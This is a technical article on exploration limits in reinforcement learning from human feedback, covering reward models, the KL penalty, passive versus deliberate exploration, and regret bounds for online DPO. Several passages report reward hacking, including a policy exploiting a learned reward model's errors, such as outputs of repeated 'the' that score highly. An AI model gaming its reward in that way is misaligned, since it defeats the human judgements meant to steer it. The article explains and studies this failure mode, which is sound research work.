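# Exploration limits in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and ways to train reward-model knowledge into a policy without exploring

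## How human comparisons train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its answers. A language model writes by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Pretraining on large amounts of text makes it good at continuing almost any kind of text, but not necessarily at answering requests well. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* builds the subject on using these preferences in place of a reward that no one can specify.

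Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summarising text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version that later recipes build on, which OpenAI used to train a family of models called InstructGPT. Human raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

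Much of reinforcement learning is about finding good behaviour that the learner has not yet tried. Because of the details of its pipeline, RLHF does less of this than you might expect from its name.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

A reinforcement learner takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and training changes the policy to increase the average reward. In Lambert's example, a thermostat at first switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. Switching the heater on in a cold room and off in a warm one earns more reward, so the policy converges on those actions over many rounds of trial and error.

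The learner sees a reward only for the action it takes. A doctor who prescribes one drug sees how the patient does on that drug and learns nothing about the alternatives. Each choice therefore has to earn reward now (exploiting) and provide information for later (exploring). *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) shows how the obvious strategy can fail with only two options. The safe option always gives a reward of 1/2. The risky option gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so its average reward is 3/4. The learner tries each option once, then always takes the one with the higher average so far. With probability 1/4, the single trial of the risky option gives 0, and the learner takes the safe option forever. More data doesn't correct the mistake, because all of it comes from the safe option.

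There are three standard remedies:

- Random actions (ε-greedy): take the best-looking action most of the time and a random one otherwise, say one time in ten, as in the example in *Learning to Play* (2026).
- A bonus for uncertainty (the upper confidence bound method): score each action by its average reward plus a margin that shrinks as trials accumulate, and take the highest total.
- Sampling from beliefs (posterior or Thompson sampling): keep a probability distribution over how good each action might be, draw one guess from it, and take the action that is best under that guess.

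With n actions and T rounds, Foster and Rakhlin bound the total reward lost by ε-greedy at roughly n^(1/3) · T^(2/3). Their bound for the upper confidence bound method is roughly √(nT), which is much smaller over a long run. ε-greedy loses more because it keeps trying actions at random, including those the data has already ruled out.

For text, the policy is the language model, which gives response y to prompt x with probability π(y|x). *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an action, chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000 in the LLaMA models. Ouyang and colleagues trained with the whole response as one action, which earns one reward and ends the episode. Either way, a vocabulary of 32,000 allows about 10^450 different responses of a hundred tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, so plain ε-greedy exploration, which tries actions at random, would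 be useless here.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and a score

OpenAI began with GPT-3 and a team of about forty contractors. The contractors wrote model answers, and the resulting dataset covered about 13,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers by minimising, on average over the dataset,

loss = −log π(y|x)

where y is the human-written answer. The loss is small when the model gives that answer a high probability. Because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the model in effect learns to predict each next token of the demonstration. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model serves later as the reference model, π_ref.

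Chaudhari and colleagues note that supervised fine-tuning on good summaries copies the examples without any criterion for what makes a summary good. The next step is meant to recover that criterion from human rankings. For about 33,000 prompts, OpenAI showed labellers between four and nine responses from its models and asked them to rank the set. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so labellers can produce many comparisons with little effort. The comparisons are noisy, since labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

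The reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, r(x, y). To get from comparisons to numbers, RLHF uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(y beats y′) = exp(r(x, y)) / (exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′)))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. Equal scores give each response an even chance; a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as likely as possible. If y_w is the response a labeller preferred and y_l the other one, the loss on that pair is

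loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a gap into a probability. Each pair pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down. The push is strong when the model had the order wrong, and faint when it already had a wide gap the right way round.

Adding 100 to every score does not change the formula's predictions, so a score of 2.1 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the human demonstrations averaged 0. The formula also assumes that one number per response can represent what people want from it. To test whether reward models could predict the preferences of people whose choices they weren't trained on, OpenAI split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of the choices of labellers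 in the group left out. These rates are not far from the rate at which labellers agree with each other.

### Training against the score

The last step needs prompts but no new human labels. OpenAI used 31,000 of them. The policy starts as a copy of the supervised model, writes a response to each prompt, and receives the reward model's score. Training maximises

J(π) = average over y ∼ π of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

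where y ∼ π means that the policy itself samples the responses. The first term is the score. The second is the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of that log ratio over the policy's own responses:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y ∼ π of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. If the reference model splits evenly between two responses and the policy writes one of them nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.37. The weight β sets the size of the penalty for divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point and leaves it less room to raise its score.

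Ouyang and colleagues added the KL penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after the true quality of the answers has begun to fall. The regularisation chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that in bad cases the output degenerates into repeated text, sudden changes of language or plausible-looking mathematics with absurd answers, and that most RLHF implementations still use a KL term as of 2026. The penalised objective has an exact optimum, which is a reweighted version of the reference model. For its final models, OpenAI also mixed some ordinary pretraining into the updates, because RLHF alone had worsened results on some public benchmarks.

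No one can compute the average in J(π) over all possible responses, so training estimates it from samples. The basic estimate is the policy gradient:

∇J = average over y ∼ π of [ ( r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − b ) · ∇log π(y|x) ]

The gradient ∇log π(y|x) is the direction to move the model's parameters to make response y more likely. The bracket in front of it is the response's score after the penalty, minus a baseline b, which is roughly the policy's average for that prompt. The update therefore makes better-than-average responses more likely and worse ones less likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a version that limits how far a single update can move the policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, replaces the bracket with a simpler signal, the Bradley-Terry probability that one of two sampled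 responses beats the other, minus 1/2. Its KL term pulls the policy towards a running average of its own recent parameters instead of a frozen reference model.

All these variants average over responses that the policy itself writes. If an excellent response has a probability of one in a billion, a training run that samples a few million responses will almost certainly never produce it. The gradient estimate then contains no information about that response, however high its score would have been.

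### Two things called exploration

Writers on RLHF use "exploration" for two different activities, and a fix for one may do nothing for the other.

One exploration problem is finding responses that a fixed reward model scores highly. Suppose the best reply to a request for a bedtime story is a story told in the second person, and the reward model would already score such a story near the top, but the policy hardly ever writes one. More samples or a better search would solve this, which takes computing but no further human input.

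The other activity is gathering new human judgements on unfamiliar responses. Suppose the policy often writes second-person stories, but no labeller has ever compared one with an ordinary story. The reward model still scores these stories, but its scores are guesses, and more searching against it cannot improve them. To improve them, someone has to pay labellers to compare the stories and then refit the reward model.

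InstructGPT's PPO step trains the policy against a fixed reward model. Ouyang and colleagues note that the cycle can be repeated by collecting comparisons on the current best policy, fitting a new reward model to them and training a new policy. In practice, most of their comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from models trained with PPO, so the reward model learned mostly from the kind of text the models produced before PPO.

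In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) studied the gathering of judgements on its own by freezing the language model and varying only which pairs of responses were compared. They used the learned reward model to select outputs by best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Any gain had to come from a better reward model, since the frozen language model kept generating the same sorts of response.

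### Passive or deliberate, on-policy or offline

Passive exploration tries only the responses that the policy happens to produce by random sampling. When Dwaracherla and colleagues wrote, this was the standard way to choose pairs for human comparison. Developers sampled one response, kept sampling until they got a different one, and sent both to a rater. Deliberate exploration chooses responses because they are novel or because their reward is uncertain.

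Asghari and colleagues illustrate the difference between passive sampling and deliberate selection with a prompt that asks whether a remark about water-rich foods is positive or negative in sentiment. The policy writes sixteen responses, and an ensemble of a hundred small networks attached to the reward model estimates, for each pair, how likely a rater is to prefer one response to the other. The estimates vary least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a rater's choice between those teaches the reward model nothing about sentiment. They vary most for "positive" and "Neutral.", where the choice shows which sentiment the rater thinks is correct. Passive sampling can send raters either pair, while the deliberate rule picks the one with the most variation.

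The rule selects which responses raters judge, but it still chooses from sixteen that the policy wrote by ordinary sampling. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) goes further and adds an exploration bonus to the policy's training objective, so that the policy writes less familiar responses.

Training can also be either on-policy, using responses sampled from the current policy, or offline, using a dataset of responses fixed before policy training starts. Suppose a policy begins by answering every question in five paragraphs and, after a thousand updates, answers in two sentences. On-policy training scores the two-sentence answers, so if they are too curt, the score drops and the policy moves back towards longer ones. Offline training keeps using the original five-paragraph answers, which provide no evidence that the new ones are too short. Direct preference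 optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses with no separate reward model, is offline in its original form.

The literature is loose with the word "offline", and it causes real confusion. Asghari and colleagues compare four versions of RLHF and call one of them offline because its human comparisons all come from the starting model. Its policy nevertheless trains on fresh samples of its own, which makes that part on-policy in the sense above. Their four versions differ in what the rater sees (in these experiments a simulated rater, built from a larger model that had learned from real human feedback):

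| Version | Pairs the rater compares | Responses the policy trains on |
|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Two samples from the starting model | Samples from the current policy |
| Periodic RLHF | Two samples from the latest retrained policy, replaced every 400 batches of 64 prompts | Samples from the current policy |
| Online RLHF | Two picked at random from sixteen samples of the current policy | Samples from the current policy |
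| Information-directed exploration | The pair, among sixteen samples of the current policy, with the most uncertain outcome | Samples from the current policy |

Online RLHF in this table is fully on-policy, but it explores passively, by sampling from its own policy, so it can keep missing responses that the policy rarely produces. Xie and colleagues argue that fresh samples do not fix poor coverage, which occurs when the reference model gives too little probability to the responses a better policy would produce. They were responding to the many researchers who had blamed the weaknesses of offline DPO on its lack of fresh samples. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), early online methods relied mainly on passive exploration, and a growing number of later algorithms add explicit exploration bonuses.

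A non-exploring method trains the policy towards a target set by a reward model or a teacher model, with no mechanism for seeking out novel or uncertain responses. Such a method can still sample heavily. For example, it can draw a hundred responses per prompt from a frozen model and fine-tune on the highest-scoring one, but all hundred will be responses the frozen model was already likely to produce. A student model can also write its own responses while a teacher grades each token, which is on-policy but does not search for novelty. Ordinary policy-gradient RLHF has no mechanism for seeking novelty either, but each update changes what the policy samples next. When a rare response scores well, that response and similar ones become more likely in later samples.

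## What RLHF leaves out of general reinforcement learning

In most reinforcement learning, an action changes the state the learner acts in next. Lambert's example in *Lecture 1* of his RLHF course is CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The state is the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The learner pushes the cart left or right, physics determines the next state, and each step with the pole still up earns a reward of 1. A push can earn the reward now and still make the pole fall a second later, so the learner has to find out which states lead to a fall.

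RLHF has no such chain of states, because each episode ends after a single response. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls this a degenerate decision process, with one state and one step. It is a contextual bandit problem, like the doctor's choice of a drug.

Lambert's textbook lists most of the differences between the two settings. They don't all push the search in the same direction:

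| | General reinforcement learning | RLHF | Effect on the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | One move among many in an episode | A whole response | Little by itself |
| Transitions | Often unknown, sometimes random | Known: each token joins the end of the text | Easier |
| Situations | Actions lead to new states | Prompts come from a fixed set | Narrower: no new tasks |
| Feedback along the way | The environment responds to each action | None before the final score | Narrower: no clues for a second attempt |
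| Reward | Part of the task | A learned model of human preferences | Shorter: the score becomes unreliable |
| Starting policy | Often random | A fine-tuned language model | Easier near its habits, harder far from them |

In RLHF, the policy doesn't have to explore to learn how its actions change the state, because each action just adds a token to the text. Adding "cat" to "the" always gives "the cat", whereas a CartPole learner has to discover what a push does. A developer can also restart generation from any partial response, but can rarely restart a robot from the middle of a movement.

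The fixed prompts have a more mixed effect. Since a response never determines the next prompt, the policy doesn't have to get through the early stages of a task to practise the later ones, but it also can't reach a task that isn't in the dataset. And because its only feedback is a single score at the end of the response, it can't try something, see that it failed and change course, as a programmer can after reading an error message.

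### One action or many

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) write RLHF as a decision process in which each token, rather than the whole response, is an action. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the transition appends the next token to the text. Apart from the KL term, the reward is zero until the token that ends the response. They point out that common practice is inconsistent, because developers fit the reward model as if each response were one action but run PPO as if each token were one.

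For exploration, the choice between these descriptions matters less than it seems. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so

∇log π(y|x) = sum over t of ∇log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

where y_t is the t-th token. Multiply both sides by the final score minus a baseline, and the update for one big action turns out to equal the sum of the updates for many small ones. The policy samples the same responses with the same probabilities either way.

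Treating each token as an action makes the number of possible actions look much smaller. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) counts |V|^l possible actions for whole sequences, where |V| is the vocabulary size and l the length, and |V| × l after splitting them into tokens. For a hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, the count falls from about 10^450 to 3.2 million. But the smaller figure counts choices made one at a time, and an ordinary reward model scores only complete responses.

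*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) tested the two views on summarising and dialogue, using GPT-4 in place of human judges. Its closest comparison is between two simple policy-gradient methods, one treating the response as a single action and the other treating each token as an action. On summarising, the single-action method beat the dataset's own summaries 70.7% of the time, and the token method did so 70.4% of the time. On dialogue, the single-action method led by 1.5 points with one base model and 3 with another. PPO did much worse, winning 32.0% of the time on dialogue with the Llama model, against 55.3% for the single-action method. That gap is weak evidence about the effect of action size, because PPO differs in other ways too, and its responses in that experiment averaged only 16.5 tokens, so the run may have gone badly.

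Splitting up the response can help with a different problem, working out which parts of it affected the score. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) learns a separate reward for each token from the preference data and then trains on those rewards. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) compared four sizes of action and got the best results from short segments, longer than a token and shorter than a sentence. It also found that finer actions don't always beat whole responses. Assigning credit more precisely makes learning from a sampled response faster, but the policy still has to sample that response first.

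### Lambert's argument, 2023

In October 2023 Lambert published *RLHF lit. review #1 and missing pieces in RLHF* in his newsletter, Interconnects. He described exploration as autonomous data collection, which lets a reinforcement learner solve tasks beyond the situations it started in. He argued that RLHF has no equivalent. It combines prompts, the comparisons used to train the reward model, and what the policy can already write, but it never rewards the policy for producing something new. The only exception he noted was text that exploits the reward model's errors. "Right now, the exploration is by paying people to create data," he wrote, an approach he did not find elegant.

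Lambert also gave a structural reason. RLHF treats each response as one action, so the algorithm never trains on a sequence of actions in which an early step makes a later success possible. He expected exploration to return with training on multi-turn conversations between the model and a person or, more likely, another language model. At the time, the engineering was too hard, and waiting for people to reply would have slowed training almost to a halt.

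Lambert was right that RLHF gives the policy no incentive to explore, since neither the reward model's score nor the KL penalty rewards novelty. CartPole's reward doesn't either, but a CartPole learner still finds new states because a few random pushes soon take the cart somewhere unfamiliar, whereas repeated samples from a fine-tuned language model are often variations on one answer. Lambert overstated his case when he wrote that RLHF does not really collect new data, because on-policy training does produce new responses, though not new human judgements of them. His structural reason is the weakest part of the argument if it means only that developers count a response as one action, but it is much stronger if it means that nothing happens between tokens for the policy to react to.

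### Karpathy's AlphaGo comparison, 2024

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, made a different complaint in an August 2024 post called *RLHF is just barely RL*. His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that surpassed the best human Go players by playing games and training to win them. Karpathy imagined training it by RLHF instead. Developers would show people pairs of board positions, ask which they liked better, and collect perhaps 100,000 comparisons. They would then fit a reward model to the comparisons and train AlphaGo to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

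Karpathy thought this would not achieve much, because people's impressions of a position are a poor substitute for winning the game. Worse, training would soon find positions that the reward model happened to score very highly, even though they were unlike any in the comparisons. He described the same problem in language models, where an assistant starts answering many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model, for some reason, scores it as excellent. Developers can add such cases to the reward model's training data, but others appear, so they have to stop training the assistant after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

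RLHF limits search because it optimizes a learned reward, and more search against that reward eventually makes the answers worse. AlphaGo's developers could keep training for as long as it helped, because a win at Go is easy to check and impossible to fake.

Karpathy still considered RLHF useful. Most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick the best of several, so comparisons can take a model beyond what its labellers could demonstrate. But he wrote that nobody had yet convincingly shown "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain and at scale.

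### What has changed since

That last remark was soon out of date. A month later, OpenAI released o1, which Simon Willison's yearly review of the field (2025) treats as the start of the boom in training on verifiable rewards. Such rewards come from checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code. By December 2025, *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) was describing this training as the "de facto new major stage" in building a language model.

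DeepSeek used both kinds of reward, and its step counts illustrate Karpathy's point. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 responses each, or about 5.3 million responses, using rules that checked the answer and its format. They also wanted the later R1 model to give helpful and harmless answers to general questions, which required reward models. They used these preference rewards only for the last 400 steps, because longer training on them risked reward hacking, where the policy exploits the reward model. They did not use learned reward models on reasoning problems. Karpathy's objection still applies to many of the tasks people give language models, such as writing, where reliable rewards are hard to build. Guo, Yang and colleagues call large-scale reinforcement learning on such tasks an open challenge.

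R1-Zero's training kept most of RLHF's structure. The prompts were fixed, each response received one reward, and the model got no feedback from an environment while generating it. Changing the reward was enough to make a much longer training run worthwhile.

Multi-step agent training, in which the model calls a tool or edits a file, sees what happens and acts again, also changes the structure. It partly provides what Lambert wanted in 2023, and his lecture lists it as the main development of 2026. The differences Zhang and colleagues describe are that the agent sees only part of the state, its actions have uncertain results, and it may earn rewards for progress along the way. The problem of fixed prompts returns in a new form, because someone has to build the environments. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning for LLM*, Karpathy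 came to think that the main thing missing was a large, varied and high-quality set of environments.

Even with a checkable reward and an environment that responds to the agent, ordinary training can fail to solve problems that the starting model never solves. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on multi-turn coding problems. The starting model solved 69% of the problems at least once in 2,048 attempts at each. The best baseline, among both standard and exploration-focused methods, reached a 64% success rate. It could not pass 69% because it never sampled a success to learn from on the remaining problems. The paper's own method, which varies the agent's plan before it acts, reached 73%.

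### Which differences matter

The main limits on exploration in RLHF are the starting policy, which determines what responses training is likely to sample, and the learned reward, which determines how long it is safe to keep sampling.

Without the starting policy, the search for good responses would be impractical. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) suggested that vocabularies of 32,000 to 50,000 tokens were a core cause of unstable training, and reduced the number of choices by blocking unlikely tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model already narrows the choices considerably. After the first token, their Llama model put about 60% of its probability on the single likeliest token at each step and over 90% on the top sixteen. Choosing among sixteen tokens at each of a hundred steps still allows about 10^120 responses, but a full 32,000-token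 vocabulary allows about 10^450, and a much smaller share of those make sense. Guo and colleagues likewise credit pretraining on mathematics and code with giving their model plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

The same concentration makes it hard to sample good responses that depend on several unlikely choices. If a better answer needs five tokens that each have a 1% chance, the policy writes it about once in ten billion samples. Supervised fine-tuning, rather than pretraining, causes some of this narrowing. DeepSeek skipped that stage for R1-Zero because human-written solutions often leave out steps such as checking one's work, and imitating them might have kept the model from finding better ways to reason. Without it, R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English.

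How much these omissions matter depends on the goal of training. If the goal is a clear, polite answer in a sensible format, the starting model probably writes one every few attempts, and RLHF only has to make it do so most of the time. Lambert recalls that RLHF had a reputation for being "just style transfer". He thinks post-training draws out abilities the base model already has, and that doing this well is hard. DeepSeek's last training stage for R1 fits the idea that style is easy to train. It raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of which answers people would prefer, from 62.1 to 87.6, while accuracy on a mathematics competition rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The AlpacaEval gain may be somewhat inflated, because DeepSeek built its helpfulness comparisons using the prompt format of a similar benchmark.

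The defence works less well for safety. If the policy writes a harmful response once in a million samples, users of a popular chatbot will see it every day. But the response will almost never come up in training, so it goes unpenalized even if the reward model would give it a terrible score.

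## The KL penalty and the search for rare good responses

A policy can fail to use a rare good response for two reasons. The KL penalty can outweigh the response's extra reward, or the response may never appear among the training samples, so its reward never enters an update. Both problems get worse as the reference model's probability for the response falls, but sampling is often much the bigger obstacle.

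### The best policy under the penalty

To find the policy that maximises J(π), the average reward minus the KL penalty, take a single prompt x. Multiply the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) = sum over all y of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

This is the reward-tilted distribution. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his RLHF course, shows why it is optimal by measuring how far any other policy is from it. Taking logarithms of the formula gives, for each response,

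log( π(y|x) / π*(y|x) ) = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y)/β + log Z(x)

Now average both sides over the policy's own responses. The left side becomes KL(π ‖ π*), the divergence of the policy from the tilted distribution. Multiplying by −β and rearranging leaves

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The term log Z(x) depends only on the reference model and the rewards, so the policy can't change it. The divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum, and the objective's value there is β · log Z(x). *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same proof to an agent's whole sequence of states instead of a single response.

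Maximising the penalised reward is therefore the same as moving the policy towards a fixed target. The reference model, reward model and β determine this target before training starts. But Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute for a language model, so training has to approach the target through samples.

### The formula as Bayes' rule

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs. Bayes' rule starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis, multiplies it by how well the hypothesis fits the evidence, and rescales the results into posterior probabilities. Here the prior is the reference model, exp(r(x, y)/β) plays the part of the evidence, and the posterior is the reward-tilted distribution. The comparison is easiest to see in the odds between two responses,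 where Z(x) cancels:

π*(y|x) / π*(y′|x) = [ π_ref(y|x) / π_ref(y′|x) ] · exp( (r(x, y) − r(x, y′)) / β )

A doctor does the same calculation when interpreting a test. A positive result multiplies the odds of a disease, but a very rare disease can still be unlikely afterward. In RLHF, β determines how strong the evidence is. A reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 55 at β = 0.25.

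On this reading, the reinforcement learning step is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior that is too hard to work with directly by finding the closest distribution a given model can represent. Korbak and colleagues think the main advantage of this view is that it separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. A fine-tuned model can behave badly because the target was wrong or because training never got near a good target. Developers can also approximate the same target in other ways, such as sampling from the reference model and rejecting some of the samples.

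They also doubt that reinforcement learning is the right framework. They argue that maximising reward without a KL penalty makes language models degenerate, while methods that minimise a divergence without being reinforcement learning work well. Later evidence weakens the first claim. Lambert shows a run on a 7-billion-parameter model with a verifiable reward and no KL penalty (β = 0), in which the reward climbs over about a million episodes and the divergence from the starting model rises and then levels off. He calls this a healthy shape. The Bayesian account of the target doesn't depend on the wider argument, because it follows from the algebra.

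Because the evidence only multiplies the prior, a response with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero whatever its reward. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that a policy giving such a response any positive probability has an infinite KL divergence from the reference, so its value under the penalised objective is minus infinity.

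Exact zeros are unusual in practice, since a language model's output layer gives every token some probability. For responses that are merely rare, the formula sets a ceiling. Let R_max be the gap between the highest and lowest possible rewards. Z(x) is an average of exp(r/β), so it can't be smaller than that term at the lowest reward, and therefore

π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ exp(R_max/β)

If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β = 1, the best policy is at most 2.7 times as likely as the reference model to produce any given response. At β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000 times.

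### Three responses to one prompt

Suppose a prompt has three responses. A is the reference model's usual answer, B is less common and somewhat better, and C is excellent but very rare. Each letter can also stand for a family of similar texts with the same reward, since a single hundred-token text usually has a tiny probability.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
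|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1 | 76.5% | 46.5% | 0.1% |
| B | 9.99% | 2 | 23.1% | 38.1% | 0.6% |
| C | 0.01% | 5 | 0.5% | 15.4% | 99.3% |

C starts at odds of 1 to 999 against B. At β = 1, its 3-point reward advantage multiplies those odds by about 20, which still leaves B about 50 times as likely as C. At β = 0.25, it multiplies them by about 163,000, and C gets almost all the probability. C is the most likely response when β is below about 0.43.

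So at β = 0.25, the best policy under the KL penalty writes C nearly every time. But the policy starts as a copy of the reference model and has to sample C before any update can reinforce it. Whatever the value of β, the chance that this starting policy misses C in n draws is 0.9999^n, which falls to one half only after about 6,900 draws. Asghari and colleagues drew sixteen responses per prompt. At that rate, the policy would need more than 400 visits to the same prompt for an even chance of sampling C at least once.

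A run that samples only A and B will converge towards the best mix of the two, which at β = 0.25 is about 14% A and 86% B. This mix has a penalised value of 1.46, compared with 2.70 for the true optimum. The training curves would not reveal the gap, because the reward rises and then levels off as it would in a successful run.

The two obstacles also grow at very different rates as a response gets rarer. The penalty for always writing a response is β times the logarithm of one over its reference probability, while the expected number of draws needed to see it is one over that probability. If C were a million times rarer, the value of β below which C is the most likely response in the optimum would fall only from about 0.43 to about 0.14. The number of draws needed for an even chance of seeing C would rise from 6,900 to 6.9 billion.

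In one respect, learning to produce C is harder in this example than in real training, where a language model shares its parameters across prompts. If the model samples a response like C on an easier prompt, the update can make such a response more likely on this prompt too. This helps more when good responses to different prompts have something in common, such as a format or a habit of checking one's work, than when C depends on an idea that only this prompt requires.

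### What happens without the penalty

Some developers have stopped using the penalty. Lambert reports that the recipe for GLM-5, a Chinese open-weight model, removes it to speed up improvement. He also reports that the recent recipes for Kimi, another Chinese model family, have no reference policy. In his group's work on agents that operate a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe set β to zero. These recipes rely largely on verifiable rewards, so there is less over-optimisation for a penalty to prevent.

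With β = 0, the best policy in the example writes C every time. Training still needs about 6,900 draws for an even chance of sampling C, because the policy starts with the same probabilities. It may need more if early updates raise B's probability at the expense of everything else, since C then becomes rarer than it was at the start and no penalty pulls the policy back.

Sampling can keep a policy near its starting point even without a KL penalty. Lambert cites experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which several different policies could solve a new task, and on-policy reinforcement learning tended to find ones that diverged little from the original model. On-policy data accounted for the whole difference from supervised fine-tuning. This fits the example, since an on-policy method can only reinforce responses it already samples, and the successful ones it finds most easily are close to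 what the original model writes.

Solving the sampling problem does not remove the limit set by the KL penalty either. Suppose a person writes C by hand and the developer adds it to the training data. Training no longer depends on the policy sampling C, but at β = 1 the best policy still produces C only 0.5% of the time.

### How long passive exploration can fail

Xie and colleagues turned this kind of example into a theorem about online DPO, which samples pairs of responses from the current policy, has them labelled, and refits the policy by DPO after each round. They proved that for any β below (log 2)/8, or about 0.087, there is a reference model for which online DPO can stay at least 1/8 below the optimal penalised value for

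½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds

It does so with a probability that doesn't shrink as β falls. At β = 0.01, this comes to about 134,000 rounds.

The construction has one prompt and two responses, a good one with reward 1 and an ordinary one with reward 1/2. The reference model gives the good response with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)), which is about 4 in a million at β = 0.01. The example depends on this choice of ε. Always giving the good response incurs a KL penalty of β · log(1/ε) = 1/8 but gains 1/2 in reward, so the best policy gives it often even though the reference model almost never does.

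In the first round, both samples are almost certain to be the ordinary response. A comparison between two identical responses contains no information, and the DPO loss on it is log 2 for every policy. The reference model therefore minimises the loss as well as any other policy, so the learner can keep it and start the next round with the same odds. Each round has a probability of at least 1 − 2ε of producing two ordinary responses, so over 1/(2ε) rounds the learner has roughly a 37% chance of never sampling the good response.

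Since every policy ties on an uninformative pair, Xie and colleagues have to assume that the learner breaks the tie in favour of the reference model. Real training would usually do the same, because the gradient of a constant loss is zero and the parameters don't move. A more serious reservation is that the bound is strong only when β is very small:

| β | Rounds for which online DPO can fail |
|---|---|
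| 0.05 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 259 |
| 0.01 | 134,000 |
| 0.005 | 36 billion |

In their experiments, Xie and colleagues set β to 0.1, which is outside the range the theorem covers. The reward scale also matters, since doubling every reward has the same effect on the optimum as halving β, so the table doesn't apply directly to a real reward model. The theorem shows that passive exploration can fail for an exponentially long time, but not that this happens in a typical RLHF run.

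### Few labels, many samples

To tell whether a particular reference model is in trouble, you need a measure of how badly it covers the good responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, use the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the optimal policy's probability for a response and the reference model's:

C_cov = maximum over x and y of π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

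It is roughly the number of responses you must draw from the reference model before a good one turns up. In the example with A, B and C, C has the largest ratio, about 9,900 at β = 0.25 and only 46 at β = 1. C is equally rare under the reference model in both cases, but at β = 1 the optimal policy rarely produces it, so missing it lowers the penalised value by only 0.005, compared with 1.24 at β = 0.25.

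Foster and colleagues count two costs separately. T_data is the number of responses that someone has to label with a reward, and T_comp is the number of responses that the algorithm has to sample from a model. For online DPO they give a lower bound on the labels, up to constant factors:

T_data ≥ min{ C_cov, exp(R_max/β) }

The exponential term is there because, by the ceiling derived earlier, the coverage coefficient can never exceed it.

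Deliberate exploration gets round this bound. With XPO, the method that adds an exploration bonus to DPO, the number of labels needed to get within ε of the optimum is at most on the order of

T_data ≤ d² · log(1/δ) / ε²

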